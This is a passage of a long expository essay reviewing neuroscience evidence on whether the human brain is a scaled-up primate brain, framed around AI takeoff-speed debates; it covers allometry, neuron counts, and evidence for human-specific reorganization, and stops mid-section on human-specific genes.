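# Is the Human Brain a Scaled-Up Primate Brain, and Does That Make Further Gains in Intelligence Easy?

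## The question and how brains are compared

Living humans have an average brain volume of about 1,330 millilitres (ml), and chimpanzees about 405 ml. The two species share an ancestor that lived some seven million years ago, and the few skulls from around that time held brains no larger than a chimpanzee's. Neuroscientists disagree about what else changed as the human brain grew. The scaled-up account holds that the human brain has the features expected of an ordinary primate brain its size. The reorganization account holds that human cognition depends on changes in brain regions, connections or cells beyond those that come with size.

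Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in this dispute because a fairly modest physical change accompanied an enormous change in what a species could do. They want to know the marginal return on improving intelligence near the human level, meaning how much more intelligence, or benefit from it, comes from one more unit of neurons, energy, computing power or research. AI systems at about the human level could move far past it quickly if the return is high, but they could stay near that level for a long time if the return is low.

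Anatomists study what kind of brain humans have largely by weighing, counting and tracing. Drawing conclusions from the human brain about the return on further intelligence means inferring from the history of one lineage, and that inference needs premises that anatomy cannot supply. These include why brains stopped growing where they did, and how much of human achievement belongs to single brains rather than to knowledge built up over generations. Someone can therefore accept every anatomical measurement and still reject the inference.

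The question entered AI forecasting through a 2008 blog debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected it to last decades, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected it to last between a few hours and a few years. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued in detail for large returns, using the evolution of the human brain as part of his evidence. His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), addressed the anatomy in *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014), an interview with the neuroscientist best known for arguing that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain.

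Yudkowsky started from algorithms rather than that anatomy. He thought most differences between humans and chimpanzees were "almost certainly algorithmic", a matter of how the brain processes information more than of how much tissue it has, and he therefore expected large gains from better algorithms. Others reach the same forecast from the opposite premise. They argue that if a chimpanzee-like brain needed only to grow, adding hardware to a working design brings large gains. In Astral Codex Ten's version, chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans about four times as many as chimpanzees, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. Since opposite premises lead to the same forecast, it is unclear how much the forecast depends on the anatomy.

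The word "easy" can mean several things here. An improvement in intelligence may require little extra hardware, little research effort or little calendar time, and it can be easy in one of these ways without being easy in the others. A company with enough money can buy ten times as many chips without having a new idea, provided that someone has already made the chips. A better algorithm may take years of research and then run immediately on existing machines. In human evolution the extra hardware was modest, a little over a threefold increase in brain volume. The increase took about seven million years, which is long by human standards but under two per cent of the 500 million or so since the early evolution of animals. Nobody has a good measure of how much "research" natural selection did along the way. Claims about takeoff are mostly about time, whereas brain anatomy bears most directly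 on hardware, so an argument from anatomy to takeoff also has to show how hardware relates to time.

### Allometry

Larger animals have larger brains, though not in proportion to their bodies. Biologists usually describe the relation with a power law, y = a·x^b, where y is brain mass, x is body mass, a is a constant that sets the general level, and b is the scaling exponent. Taking logarithms gives log y = log a + b·log x, a straight line with slope b. Biologists call this kind of regular relation between the sizes of two parts allometry.

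A widely used version comes from Harry Jerison, who studied the brains of living and fossil animals. *The impact of locomotion on the brain evolution of squirrels* gives it as expected brain = 0.12 × (body mass)^0.67, with both masses in grams. A mammal of 1 kilogram should have a brain of about 12 grams, and a mammal of 8 kilograms a brain of about 50 grams. The second mammal is eight times as heavy, but its brain is only about four times as heavy, so the brain's share of body mass falls by half, from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent. The rule predicts this smaller share from the animal's size alone.

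The same reasoning applies to parts of the brain, where it causes more confusion. Suppose a region grows with an exponent of 1.2 relative to the rest of the brain. If the rest becomes three times as large, the region becomes about 3.7 times as large (3^1.2), and its size relative to the rest goes up by a quarter. An anatomist who compared only the percentages would conclude that evolution had favoured the region, even though the same scaling rule fully accounts for its size. The region's size is evidence of reorganization only if it departs from the scaling line.

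### The encephalization quotient

The encephalization quotient, or EQ, is a species' whole-brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body mass. Jerison's formula gives an expected brain mass of about 190 grams for a 60-kilogram person. The actual mass is 1,330 grams, taking 1 ml of brain as 1 gram, so the human EQ is about 7.

That EQ of 7 depends on which animals are used to fit the line. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reports a human EQ of between 7 and 8 when compared with mammals in general, but only a little over 3 when compared with anthropoid primates, the group of monkeys, apes and humans. The human brain was only 10 per cent away from the size predicted by the line for her own sample of primates. She concludes that the great apes are the exception, with bodies too large for their brains, the gorilla most of all. She also doubts that EQ tracks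 intelligence, since capuchin monkeys have much higher EQs than gorillas but do worse on cognitive tests.

Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, object to the 10 per cent figure on two grounds. First, related species resemble each other through shared ancestry, so a regression that treats them as independent data points can mislead. Second, the calculation included humans among the species used to fit the line, which pulls the line towards the human value being tested. They left out all hominins (members of the human line after its split from the chimpanzee line), accounted for shared ancestry, and predicted a brain of 438 ml for a primate of human body mass. The observed value, which comes from fossil skulls, was 1,478 ml, or 238 per cent more than predicted. With the average of 1,330 ml for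 living humans, the excess is closer to 200 per cent, so the brain is still about three times the predicted size.

Miller and colleagues are right on the narrow point that the human brain is very large for the human body. But the scaled-up account does not depend on the 10 per cent figure, because its main claim is about how the contents of a primate brain change with brain size, not body mass.

### A curve instead of a line

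Every quotient so far assumes that brain and body size follow a straight line on logarithmic axes. In *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024) analysed 1,504 mammals and found a curve instead, with brain size rising less and less steeply as bodies get larger. In the largest mammals, brain size changes about 44 per cent less per unit of body mass than in the smallest. Theorists had long argued over whether the true exponent was 0.67, derived from the geometry of surfaces, or 0.75, derived from energy requirements. This evidence suggests that no single exponent holds across the whole range of body sizes.

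Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, extended the analysis to 4,679 species in seven animal classes, from insects to whales. They added a squared term to the usual equation so that the slope could change with body size, and estimated its coefficient at −0.014. This small term has a large effect at extreme body sizes. For a sperm whale, a straight line predicts a brain of about 12 kilograms and the curve predicts about 7, while the real brain weighs about 7.8. The whale's EQ is therefore 0.65 by the straight line, well below expectation, but 1.1 by the curve, slightly above it. One curve for all species also fitted the data much better than a separate straight line for each class, and only five of the 51 smaller groups tested departed from it significantly.

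The bend across species seems to come from how brain size varies with body size within species. In 376 vertebrate species with at least ten measured individuals each, Baker and colleagues found that brain size rises less steeply with body size among members of large-bodied species than among members of small-bodied ones. When their model accounted for this difference, the bend across species disappeared. The difference itself remains unexplained.

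Because of the curve, modest differences in EQ may not mean much, especially between animals of very different sizes. The human brain is still unusually large for its body. Even after accounting for the curve, Venditti and colleagues estimated that relative brain size changed on the branch leading to humans at 23 times the background rate for mammals. But such fast growth is compatible with either account of what grew.

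### Three meanings of "scaled up"

Writers who call the human brain a scaled-up primate brain may have any of these claims in mind:

- **Cell number.** The brain has as many neurons and other cells as one would expect in a primate brain of its size.
- **Proportions.** Its regions have the sizes, relative to one another, that allometry predicts.
- **Circuits.** It uses the same kinds of cells, the same wiring and the same methods of learning as other primate brains, only more of them.

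A brain can be ordinary in one of these respects and unusual in another. The human brain looks ordinary in its number of cells. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas report in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014) that it fits every rule for primate cell counts that they had tested.

Comparing the proportions of brain parts gives a more mixed result. Miller and colleagues found that the human neocortex, which makes up most of the folded outer layer of the forebrain, called the cerebral cortex, is very large for the human body but not exceptional relative to the rest of the brain. The medulla, the part of the brainstem that controls breathing and heartbeat, is smaller than the rest of the brain would predict. The cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain, grew disproportionately large, but Miller and colleagues place that change at the origin of the apes, long before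 humans existed.

Circuits are the hardest to compare, and they matter most to a forecaster. Two computers can have the same number of transistors, in the same ratio of memory to processor, and run different programs. In *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, Magielse, Heuer and colleagues (2022) accept that neither the volume of the whole neocortex nor its cell counts show any human specialization, and conclude that researchers should look instead at cell types, connections and the organization of particular areas. A human specialization found there would be evidence against the claim that humans think with an ape's circuits, even if the cell counts are correct.

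### Brain sizes in the human line

Brains do not fossilize, but skulls preserve the cavity that held them, and the cavity's volume closely approximates the brain's. The averages below come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023).

| Group | Approximate date | Mean volume (ml) | Skulls | Multiple of chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | living | 405 | – | 1.0 |
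| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 million years ago | 446 | 4 | 1.1 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million to 110,000 years ago | 959 | 15 | 2.4 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000 to 200,000 years ago | 1,227 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Neanderthal | 175,000 (perhaps earlier) to 40,000 years ago | 1,415 | 25 | 3.5 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Pleistocene | before about 12,000 years ago | 1,499 | 29 | 3.7 |
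| *Homo sapiens*, living | today | 1,330 | over 500 | 3.3 |

The early samples are tiny, and the dates depend on which fossils an author assigns to a species. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a 2024 review, dates *Homo erectus* to about two million years ago, but Tattersall and colleagues assign the early African skulls to a different species. The common claim that human brains are four times the size of a chimpanzee's fits Pleistocene humans better than living ones.

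*Australopithecus* walked upright for well over a million years with a brain barely larger than an ape's, and most of the increase in brain size came within the last two million years. Brains did not grow in every branch. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall from the Indonesian island of Flores, made sophisticated tools less than 100,000 years ago with a brain of roughly 430 ml. Living people have brains about 11 per cent smaller on average than the Pleistocene *Homo sapiens* in the table.

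Researchers still disagree about whether hominin brain size increased in steps or steadily. Tattersall and colleagues read the fossil record as long periods of little change, with most increases coming when new species appeared. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, modelled the whole record and found that brains grew mainly within species, and faster in the more recent ones. Some of this disagreement is about naming, because growth within a single species becomes growth between species if an author divides that species into several short-lived ones.

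## The case that the human brain is an enlarged primate brain

A skull shows the volume of a brain but not the number of cells in it, and until 2009 nobody had directly counted the cells of a whole human brain. Textbooks gave 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells, the brain's supporting cells. When Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent asked senior neuroscientists about these figures in 2007, most thought the matter was long settled, but none could name the study that had settled it.

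Herculano-Houzel suspected that brains of the same size could hold different numbers of neurons in different species, and she needed a way to count them. Most comparative studies assumed that the numbers would be about the same. Her doubt came from comparing the capybara, a giant South American rodent with a 75-gram brain, with the capuchin monkey, which has a 52-gram brain but a much richer range of behaviour. If neurons do the brain's computing, and larger brains have more neurons, the capybara should have the richer behaviour.

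### Counting the cells

The older method, stereology, estimates cell numbers from small samples of intact tissue. It works well in a uniform region, but neurons are packed far more densely in some parts of the brain than in others, so the sampling has to be elaborate. Herculano-Houzel and Lent got rid of the unevenness by dissolving the tissue. They called their method the isotropic fractionator, "isotropic" meaning the same throughout. Herculano-Houzel (2014), in *The Isotropic Fractionator*, gives the procedure:

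1. Soak the brain in paraformaldehyde, which toughens the cell nuclei enough to survive grinding.
2. Cut it into the parts to be compared, such as the cortex and the cerebellum, and weigh each part.
3. Grind each part in a glass tube with a detergent. The detergent dissolves the cells' outer membranes but leaves the nuclei whole, so the tissue becomes a suspension of loose nuclei.
4. Add a dye that makes DNA glow blue under ultraviolet light, top up the liquid to a known volume, and shake it until the nuclei are evenly spread.
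5. Count the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope, and multiply up to the whole volume.
6. Stain some of the nuclei with an antibody to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons but not of other cells. The share that takes the stain gives the number of neurons.

Suppose the samples average 80 nuclei per 0.0001 ml, and the suspension fills 50 ml. The tissue then had 80 × 10,000 × 50 = 40 million cells. If 40 per cent of the nuclei carry NeuN, 16 million of those cells were neurons.

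The total is accurate only if every cell has exactly one nucleus. The neuron count also depends on the stain, which misses a few types of neuron, including the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, though these are too rare to change the totals much. Two independent groups compared the method with stereology and got similar results with both methods.

### Two ways to build a larger brain

Herculano-Houzel found from the counts that brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power of 1.55 across rodents and 1.06 across primates. A tenfold increase in neurons therefore makes a rodent brain about 35 times as heavy, but a primate brain only about 11 times as heavy.

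The difference comes from the size of the neurons. Glial and other non-neuronal cells are packed at much the same density in all the species examined, so if a gram of tissue has fewer neurons, each neuron, including its fibres, must take up more room. Neurons get larger as brains get larger in rodents, but stay about the same size in primates. Primates seem to be the exception, since in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, which covers 41 species, the exponent for the cortex is 1.09 in primates and 1.69 across all the other groups together.

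This may resolve the capybara puzzle. The capuchin has 3.7 billion neurons to the capybara's 1.6 billion, and about four times as many in the cortex. The owl monkey has a similar advantage over the agouti, a rodent with a brain of similar size.

The two rules can be used to estimate what a rodent or primate brain would weigh with 86 billion neurons, the human number. A capybara would need 53.75 times as many neurons as it has now, and 53.75^1.55 is about 480, so its brain would weigh 480 × 75 grams, or 36 kilograms. A capuchin would need 23.2 times as many, and 23.2^1.06 is about 28, which gives a brain of roughly 1.4 kilograms. Herculano-Houzel's figure for the rodent brain is 35 kilograms, about four times the largest brain known in any animal. Men's brains weigh about 1.5 kilograms at most adult ages, close to the primate figure.

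This comparison rules out rodent scaling for the human brain, since even an exponent of 1.4 would give the enlarged capybara a brain of 20 kilograms. It is a much weaker test of whether humans are *typical* primates. Raising the primate exponent from 1.0 to 1.1 increases the enlarged capuchin's brain from about 1.2 to 1.65 kilograms, so a human brain could differ somewhat from the primate pattern and still appear to fit it.

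### The human counts

The human figures come from *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain* (Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2009), a study by Herculano-Houzel's group. The researchers counted the cells in the brains of four Brazilian men, aged 50 to 71, who had died without dementia or other neurological disease. The brains averaged 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells, so the textbook ratio of ten glial cells to every neuron was far too high. The researchers then compared the counts with those predicted for tissue of the same mass by the primate rules, which were derived from six nonhuman species.

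| Part of the brain | Mass (g) | Neurons predicted (billions) | Neurons counted (billions) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 1,508 | 93.8 | 86.1 | −8% |
| Cerebral cortex, with its white matter | 1,233 | 22.4 | 16.3 | −27% |
| Cerebellum | 154 | 77.9 | 69.0 | −11% |
| Everything else | 118 | 0.62 | 0.69 | +11% |

Herculano-Houzel emphasises that the human cortex makes up 82 per cent of the brain's mass but has only 19 per cent of its neurons, while the cerebellum has 80 per cent of the neurons in a tenth of the mass. The cortex's share of the neurons is about the same in other primates and in rodents, which counts against the common view that its huge size in humans shows evolution favoured it over the rest of the brain. Across mammals, including humans, the cerebellum has roughly four neurons for every one in the cortex.

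The published average of 86 billion neurons comes from only four human brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) used that average and the published spread and range to work out the four individual totals, which run from 79 to 95 billion. With so few brains, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average is 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain study Goriely could find used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and got an average of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The women's brains were lighter, which might account for about half of the difference between the two averages, but among the five women heavier brains did not have more neurons. Goriely concludes that nobody knows the number of neurons in the human brain, and adds that counts for other species have the same sampling problem.

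That is a fair criticism of the 86 billion figure, but it matters less for the scaled-up account, which requires only that humans have no more neurons than expected for a primate brain of their size. The primate rule predicts about 81 billion neurons for brains as heavy as the women's. The women's count is 17 per cent below that, and the men's is 8 per cent below the prediction for their own brain weight. If the low counts are right, humans are further below the rule's predictions than Herculano-Houzel thought, but neither sample has more neurons than the rule predicts.

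The cortex is a harder case because the human cortex has 27 per cent fewer neurons than the primate rule predicts, a shortfall of six billion. On a logarithmic graph running from the smallest monkeys to humans, that gap is barely visible, at about a seventh of the distance that represents a tenfold difference. Yet Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*, a report on later work by Herculano-Houzel, puts the whole cortex of a chimpanzee at six to seven billion neurons. Azevedo and colleagues reply that the six species behind the rule deviate from it about as much as humans do. This is a good reason not to call the human cortex an outlier, but it also means that the rule is too loose to detect a difference of several billion neurons.

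The human cortical neuron count is also uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and people within each study differed by a factor of about two. The highest average is close to the primate prediction and the lowest is less than half of it. If humans do have fewer cortical neurons than predicted, a surplus of them cannot explain human intelligence. But under Herculano-Houzel's own method, fewer neurons in the same mass means larger neurons, perhaps by a third, and larger neurons may have longer or more branching fibres. Supporters of the reorganization account could reasonably want that possibility investigated.

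How the human cerebellum compares with those of other primates depends on what the prediction starts from. It has 11 per cent fewer neurons than expected for a primate cerebellum of its mass, but it weighs 154 grams, more than the 121 grams that Herculano-Houzel's rules predict for a 1.5-kilogram primate brain. Robert Barton, a co-author of Miller's study of human brain size, thinks the cerebellum matters more than most researchers have assumed. In Live Science's *Does the Brain's Cerebellum Make Humans Special?*, he says humans have 16 billion more cerebellar neurons than a scaled-up monkey brain would. The evidence is mixed on whether this enlargement began with the first apes, as Miller and colleagues hold. *Phylogenetic comparative analysis of the cerebello-cerebral system in 34 species*, a 2023 study, found no statistical evidence that apes have relatively large cerebella, though its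 results leaned that way and its samples were small.

Another objection to the rules is statistical: Herculano-Houzel fitted them without correcting for shared ancestry. Miller and colleagues criticised the same omission in her work on body size. She argues that the correction is irrelevant when the question is only how many neurons a given mass of brain contains, and she reports that a second set of five primate species gave the same relationships as the first. This is somewhat reassuring, but eleven species is still a small sample for an order as varied as the primates.

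### The great apes

Neuron counts for chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans would be the most useful, but the evidence on these species is indirect. Herculano-Houzel and the neuroscientist Jon Kaas counted cells in the cerebellums of orangutans and one gorilla. They used those counts and the primate rules to predict the size of each animal's cerebellum and cortex, and the predictions matched the real sizes. Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) gives totals of 28 billion neurons for the chimpanzee and 33 billion for the gorilla. These totals are predictions from the rules, so the claim that humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees rests on the assumption that chimpanzees follow them. Her estimates for extinct hominins, such as 62 billion neurons for *Homo erectus*, were converted from skull volumes and rest on the assumption that those species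 followed the rules too.

Whether the great apes are included matters even more to her claim that their bodies are unusually large and human brains are not. For a 70-kilogram primate, Azevedo and colleagues predict a brain of 1,247 grams if the line relating brain mass to body mass leaves out the great apes, and 557 grams if it includes them.

She argues for leaving them out on the grounds that the brain makes up about 2 per cent of body mass in most primates, including humans, but 1 per cent or less in gorillas and orangutans. Body size can also change late in an animal's growth, after the brain has nearly finished growing, so a lineage can evolve a much larger body with little change to its brain. The relation between brain mass and body mass varies with the species sampled, while the relation between brain mass and the number of neurons hardly changes.

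All this makes it plausible that apes grew large bodies, but it does not justify excluding humanity's closest relatives from the comparison and then finding that humans look normal. Miller and colleagues included apes in the comparison that found a threefold excess. Heuer and colleagues (2023), in a study of brain folding that also accounted for ancestry, likewise found that primates have large brains for their bodies and that humans stand out even among primates. Herculano-Houzel's view on body size is therefore the weaker one, though her cell counts do not depend on it.

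### Brain parts that grow together

Before the cell counts, research on how brains develop had already given a reason to expect a larger brain to keep the ordinary plan. In *Linked Regularities in the Development and Evolution of Mammalian Brains* (1995), Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington analysed 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores and found that the size of the whole brain predicts the sizes of most of its parts very well. The parts also produce their neurons in much the same order across mammals, and those that finish last become disproportionately large in large brains.

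Lateness could have this effect because neurons come from precursor cells that multiply by dividing. Suppose evolution stretches the whole schedule of development, so that the precursors of a brain region that forms early have time for one extra doubling and those of a region that forms late have time for three. The early region grows to twice its previous size and the late region to eight times, even though selection did not favor the late region specifically. The neocortex forms late, so on this view selection for almost any mental ability would tend to enlarge the whole brain together, apart from the regions for smell, and produce a huge neocortex.

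Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas agree that much of the brain scales in a regular way, but they object to the idea of a single plan for all mammals. The cortex can take up quite different shares of the brain in mammals whose brains have similar volumes, and Finlay and Darlington's approach overlooks such differences between groups. They add that the size of a whole brain cannot cause the sizes of its parts, since it is just their sum, so the causes must lie in the number and size of the cells. The human brain may well be an ordinary large primate brain, then, even if no single plan fits all mammals.

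### From more neurons to more intelligence

Herculano-Houzel infers from her neuron counts that human cognitive abilities may come mainly from having the most neurons of any primate. Among primates, species with larger brains do better on cognitive tests, and larger primate brains have proportionately more neurons. By her estimates, a gorilla has about three times as many neurons as a baboon, and a human about three times as many as a gorilla. She does not expect these two threefold increases to bring equal gains in ability. Neurons work in combination, so the benefit of adding more might grow exponentially, or jump once a brain passes some threshold. Either pattern would explain how ordinary enlargement of a primate brain could produce exceptional abilities, but she offers this only as a possibility and has not measured how ability changes with neuron count.

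Herculano-Houzel has also had to narrow her claim to neurons in the cortex. Her 2013 chapter predicted that humans have more neurons than any other animal. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) then reported 257 billion in an African elephant, three times the human total, with 97.5 per cent of them in the cerebellum.

Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi reach a similar view from psychology. In *Uniquely Human Intelligence Arose from Expanded Information Capacity* (2024), they argue that humans can process more information in general and share more of it among memory, attention and learning. They reject explanations of human thought that rely on special faculties for such things as language or social reasoning. When an ape fails a test that seems to require a uniquely human concept, it may have had to hold too much in mind at once. A difference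 in degree can then look like a difference in kind, because a learner with too little memory cannot represent certain rules at all. This fits the scaled-up account well but doesn't establish it, because a brain could gain capacity through better connections as well as through more neurons, and we can't distinguish the two with a behavioural test.

Cell counts cannot distinguish them either, because the isotropic fractionator destroys the wiring to count the cells. The method can also estimate the average size of a neuron, but this does not show how the neuron branches or what it connects to. Herculano-Houzel accepts this, and allows that changes in the relative size of cortical areas, or in the white matter beneath the front of the brain, may contribute to human cognition alongside the number of neurons.

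Growth alone would also have changed the wiring. As a primate cortex gains neurons, the number that send fibres into the white matter, where the long-distance connections run, grows only as the total number of neurons raised to the power 0.84. A human cortex has about two and a half times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, so the share with long-distance connections should be about 14 per cent lower. The scaled-up account therefore predicts some difference in wiring between the two species.

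## The case that the human brain was reorganized

Cell counts can't tell us what a brain's circuits do, so much of the case for reorganization starts from behaviour. If humans can do something that other animals cannot do at all, more of the same tissue looks like a poor explanation. The best-known argument of this kind comes from Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin’s mistake*. They accept that many animals learn relations they can perceive, such as which monkey outranks which, but argue that only humans reason about relations between relations. For example, a small child can grasp that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.

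Animals do seem to pass some tests of this ability. In one test, an animal that sees two identical objects, AA, must choose BB over CD, and an animal that sees EF must choose GH over JJ. Apes, baboons and pigeons have learned versions of it. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass just by judging how varied each display looks. They cite an experiment in which two baboons and two people learned to match sets of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. When the experimenters cut the sample to two icons, the people did as well as before, while the baboons fell to chance on the "different" trials only. The reason may be entropy, a standard measure of variety, which is 4 bits for 16 different icons, 1 bit for two different icons and 0 for any number of identical icons. The baboons seem to have compared amounts of variety and had trouble telling 1 bit from 0.

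Penn and colleagues base their prediction about the brain on LISA, a neural network that Holyoak and a colleague built to model analogy. To represent "John loves Mary", a network has to join John to the role of lover while keeping the two separate enough to recombine later. LISA does this with a second system, added to a simpler memory network, that makes the units for "John" and "lover" fire in sync. Because this was hard to build, Penn and colleagues doubt that the ability was a by-product of a larger brain. They expect the human difference to lie in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the cortex involved in planning and control, and specifically in synchronized activity among its neurons. That is a lot to conclude from one model. Artificial networks without LISA's added system now do advanced mathematics, so the difficulty of building LISA is weak evidence about what a larger brain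 could learn.

In *Symbols and mental programs*, Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues (2022) propose that humans differ from other primates in their use of symbols. They suggest that people store patterns as short mental programs, much as a programmer writes a loop instead of listing every step. In one of their tests, people watch a dot visit the eight corners of an octagon and then reproduce the order. Eight positions are more than most people can hold in mind, and they get irregular orders wrong more than half the time. They do much better if the dot traces two squares or a zigzag, since "turn 90 degrees, four times" is shorter than a list of positions. The length of the shortest program predicts how hard an order is to remember. Preschool children and Amazonian villagers with little or no schooling also remember patterned orders better.

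The researchers then tested 20 baboons for the same sensitivity by having them pick the odd one out of six four-sided shapes. People find this much easier when the five matching shapes are squares or rectangles than when they are irregular. The baboons improved with practice but did no better with squares than with irregular shapes. A standard image-recognition network predicted the baboons' errors well, but predicting educated adults' errors required a model that listed properties such as right angles and parallel sides. For preschoolers and unschooled Himba adults in Namibia, a mixture of the two models predicted errors best.

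Evidence from macaques counts against the simplest version of the explanation that Cantlon and Piantadosi would suggest, which is that baboons and other monkeys have too little mental capacity. Macaques learned, over thousands of trials, to repeat sequences of four positions, so they could hold all four in mind. The task became much easier for people of all ages when the positions followed one another around a circle, but this did not help the monkeys. Noticing a pattern may still take more capacity than storing its parts.

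Van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2023) scanned the brains of people and macaques that had learned that one item followed another. The human brains responded to mismatched pairs in either order, while the macaque brains responded only in the learned order, and mostly in sensory areas. A symbol has to work both ways, from word to thing and from thing to word, so the researchers suggest that humans evolved a network for such reversible reference.

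Penn and colleagues expect one shared system for relations, whereas Dehaene and colleagues expect changes in many circuits on both sides of the brain. In their scans, geometric sequences activated areas that also handle arithmetic, but not the classical language areas. They suggest that a single mutation may have given many circuits the same new ability, for instance by altering the cortex's layers, cell types, or dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive signals. They acknowledge that nobody has yet found the neural code for symbols.

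Other psychologists think the line between humans and animals is less secure than this. Suddendorf (2008) attributes the apparent gap to the extinction of humanity's closest relatives, and thinks it is too early to reduce it to one trait. In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, Wasserman (2008) points out that nobody knows which early experiences prepare children for relational thought, and that animals given those experiences might do better. Dehaene and colleagues cite a few macaque results that go against their own view, and nobody had yet run their sequence tests on chimpanzees. Even a sharp gap between living species would not show how evolution produced it, because the intermediate species are extinct. Deciding whether the brain grew or was reorganized therefore requires biological evidence.

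### A connection used in language

The most studied candidate for reorganization is the arcuate fasciculus, a curved bundle of fibres that links frontal language areas with the temporal lobe at the side of the brain. Part of the human bundle ends in the superior temporal gyrus, the lobe's upper ridge, and helps people repeat what they hear. A stronger part continues to the next ridge down, the middle temporal gyrus, and supports word meaning and grammar.

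Researchers trace the bundle with diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through tissue. Water moves more easily along fibres than across them, so a computer can reconstruct the fibres' likely paths, called streamlines. These are calculations, not actual fibres, and coarse scans can miss a thin bundle.

From 2008 on, such scans seemed to show that the arcuate reached the middle temporal gyrus only in humans. *Connectivity and the search for specializations in the language-capable brain*, a 2018 review, notes that the finding shaped both computational and clinical accounts of language. But a connection that looks new may be a side effect of growth. Cortex expands unevenly, so an area on the upper ridge in a monkey might sit elsewhere in a human-sized brain.

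In *What is special about the human arcuate fasciculus?*, Eichert, Verhagen and colleagues (2019) tested this possibility. They used 23 anatomical landmarks to stretch the surface of the macaque cortex onto the human one, then looked at where the macaque's arcuate would end. It still did not reach the middle or lower temporal lobe, so stretching a macaque's cortex does not produce the human arrangement. But macaques and humans have evolved separately for about 25 million years, and the change could have come at any point in that time.

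Becker, Eichner and colleagues (2025), in *Long arcuate fascicle in wild and captive chimpanzees*, scanned the brains of 20 chimpanzees that had died in the wild, in sanctuaries or in zoos, with up to 46 times the detail of earlier scans. Their main method detected a connection to the middle temporal gyrus in all 20 animals, and a stricter method, dissecting the bundle on screen, detected it in eight. The connection was weak. In the chimpanzees' left hemisphere, the link to the superior temporal gyrus was 14.3 times stronger than the link to the middle temporal gyrus, whereas in humans the link to the middle gyrus was 6.3 times stronger. The relative strength of the two links therefore differs about ninetyfold between the species (14.3 × 6.3).

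Becker and colleagues conclude that evolution strengthened a connection that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees probably already had. Not every recent study finds it in chimpanzees. In *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas*, Bryant, Camilleri and colleagues (2025) saw no arcuate fibres in the part of the chimpanzee cortex that best matched the human middle temporal gyrus, but the scans they used came from living animals and had much lower resolution, so they could easily have missed a weak link. *Evolutionary signatures in deep white matter architecture*, a 2026 study, also reports no clear lower pathway in chimpanzees. All three studies find that the human connection is much stronger.

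Whether that strengthening counts as reorganization depends on what growth alone would have done. As primate brains get larger, a smaller share of cortical neurons should send fibres over long distances, so growth alone would not obviously produce a large increase in one long-distance link. But the link seems to be absent in macaques, weak in chimpanzees and strong in humans, and brain size increases in the same order. Three species are too few to fit a reliable scaling line, let alone show that humans depart from it, so measurements in gibbons, orangutans and gorillas would help.

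Bryant and colleagues also compared the whole cortex. They described each point on its surface by its connections with 18 fibre bundles that humans, chimpanzees and macaques share, then searched the chimpanzee and macaque brains for the closest match to each human point. The human areas with the poorest matches lay mostly in the temporal and parietal lobes, with one patch in the upper frontal cortex. Many of these areas are active during language and social tasks. This pattern is closer to the changes in many circuits that Dehaene and colleagues expect than to a change centred on the prefrontal cortex.

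### Genes that only humans have

Some of the best evidence about what changed the human brain comes from genes that arose in the human line when a stretch of DNA was accidentally copied. Experimenters can test the effects of such a gene by adding it to an animal that lacks it or removing it from human cells.

ARHGAP11B arose about five million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene. A later change to a single letter of its DNA gave its protein a new ending and a new effect. In 2015 Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues activated the gene in the developing cortex of mice. Certain precursor cells became more numerous, and in about half of the embryos the normally smooth cortex began to fold. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues put the gene into marmoset fetuses, which developed a larger, more folded cortex with more neurons in its upper layers. They ended the pregnancies before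 birth, so they could not test how such a monkey would think.

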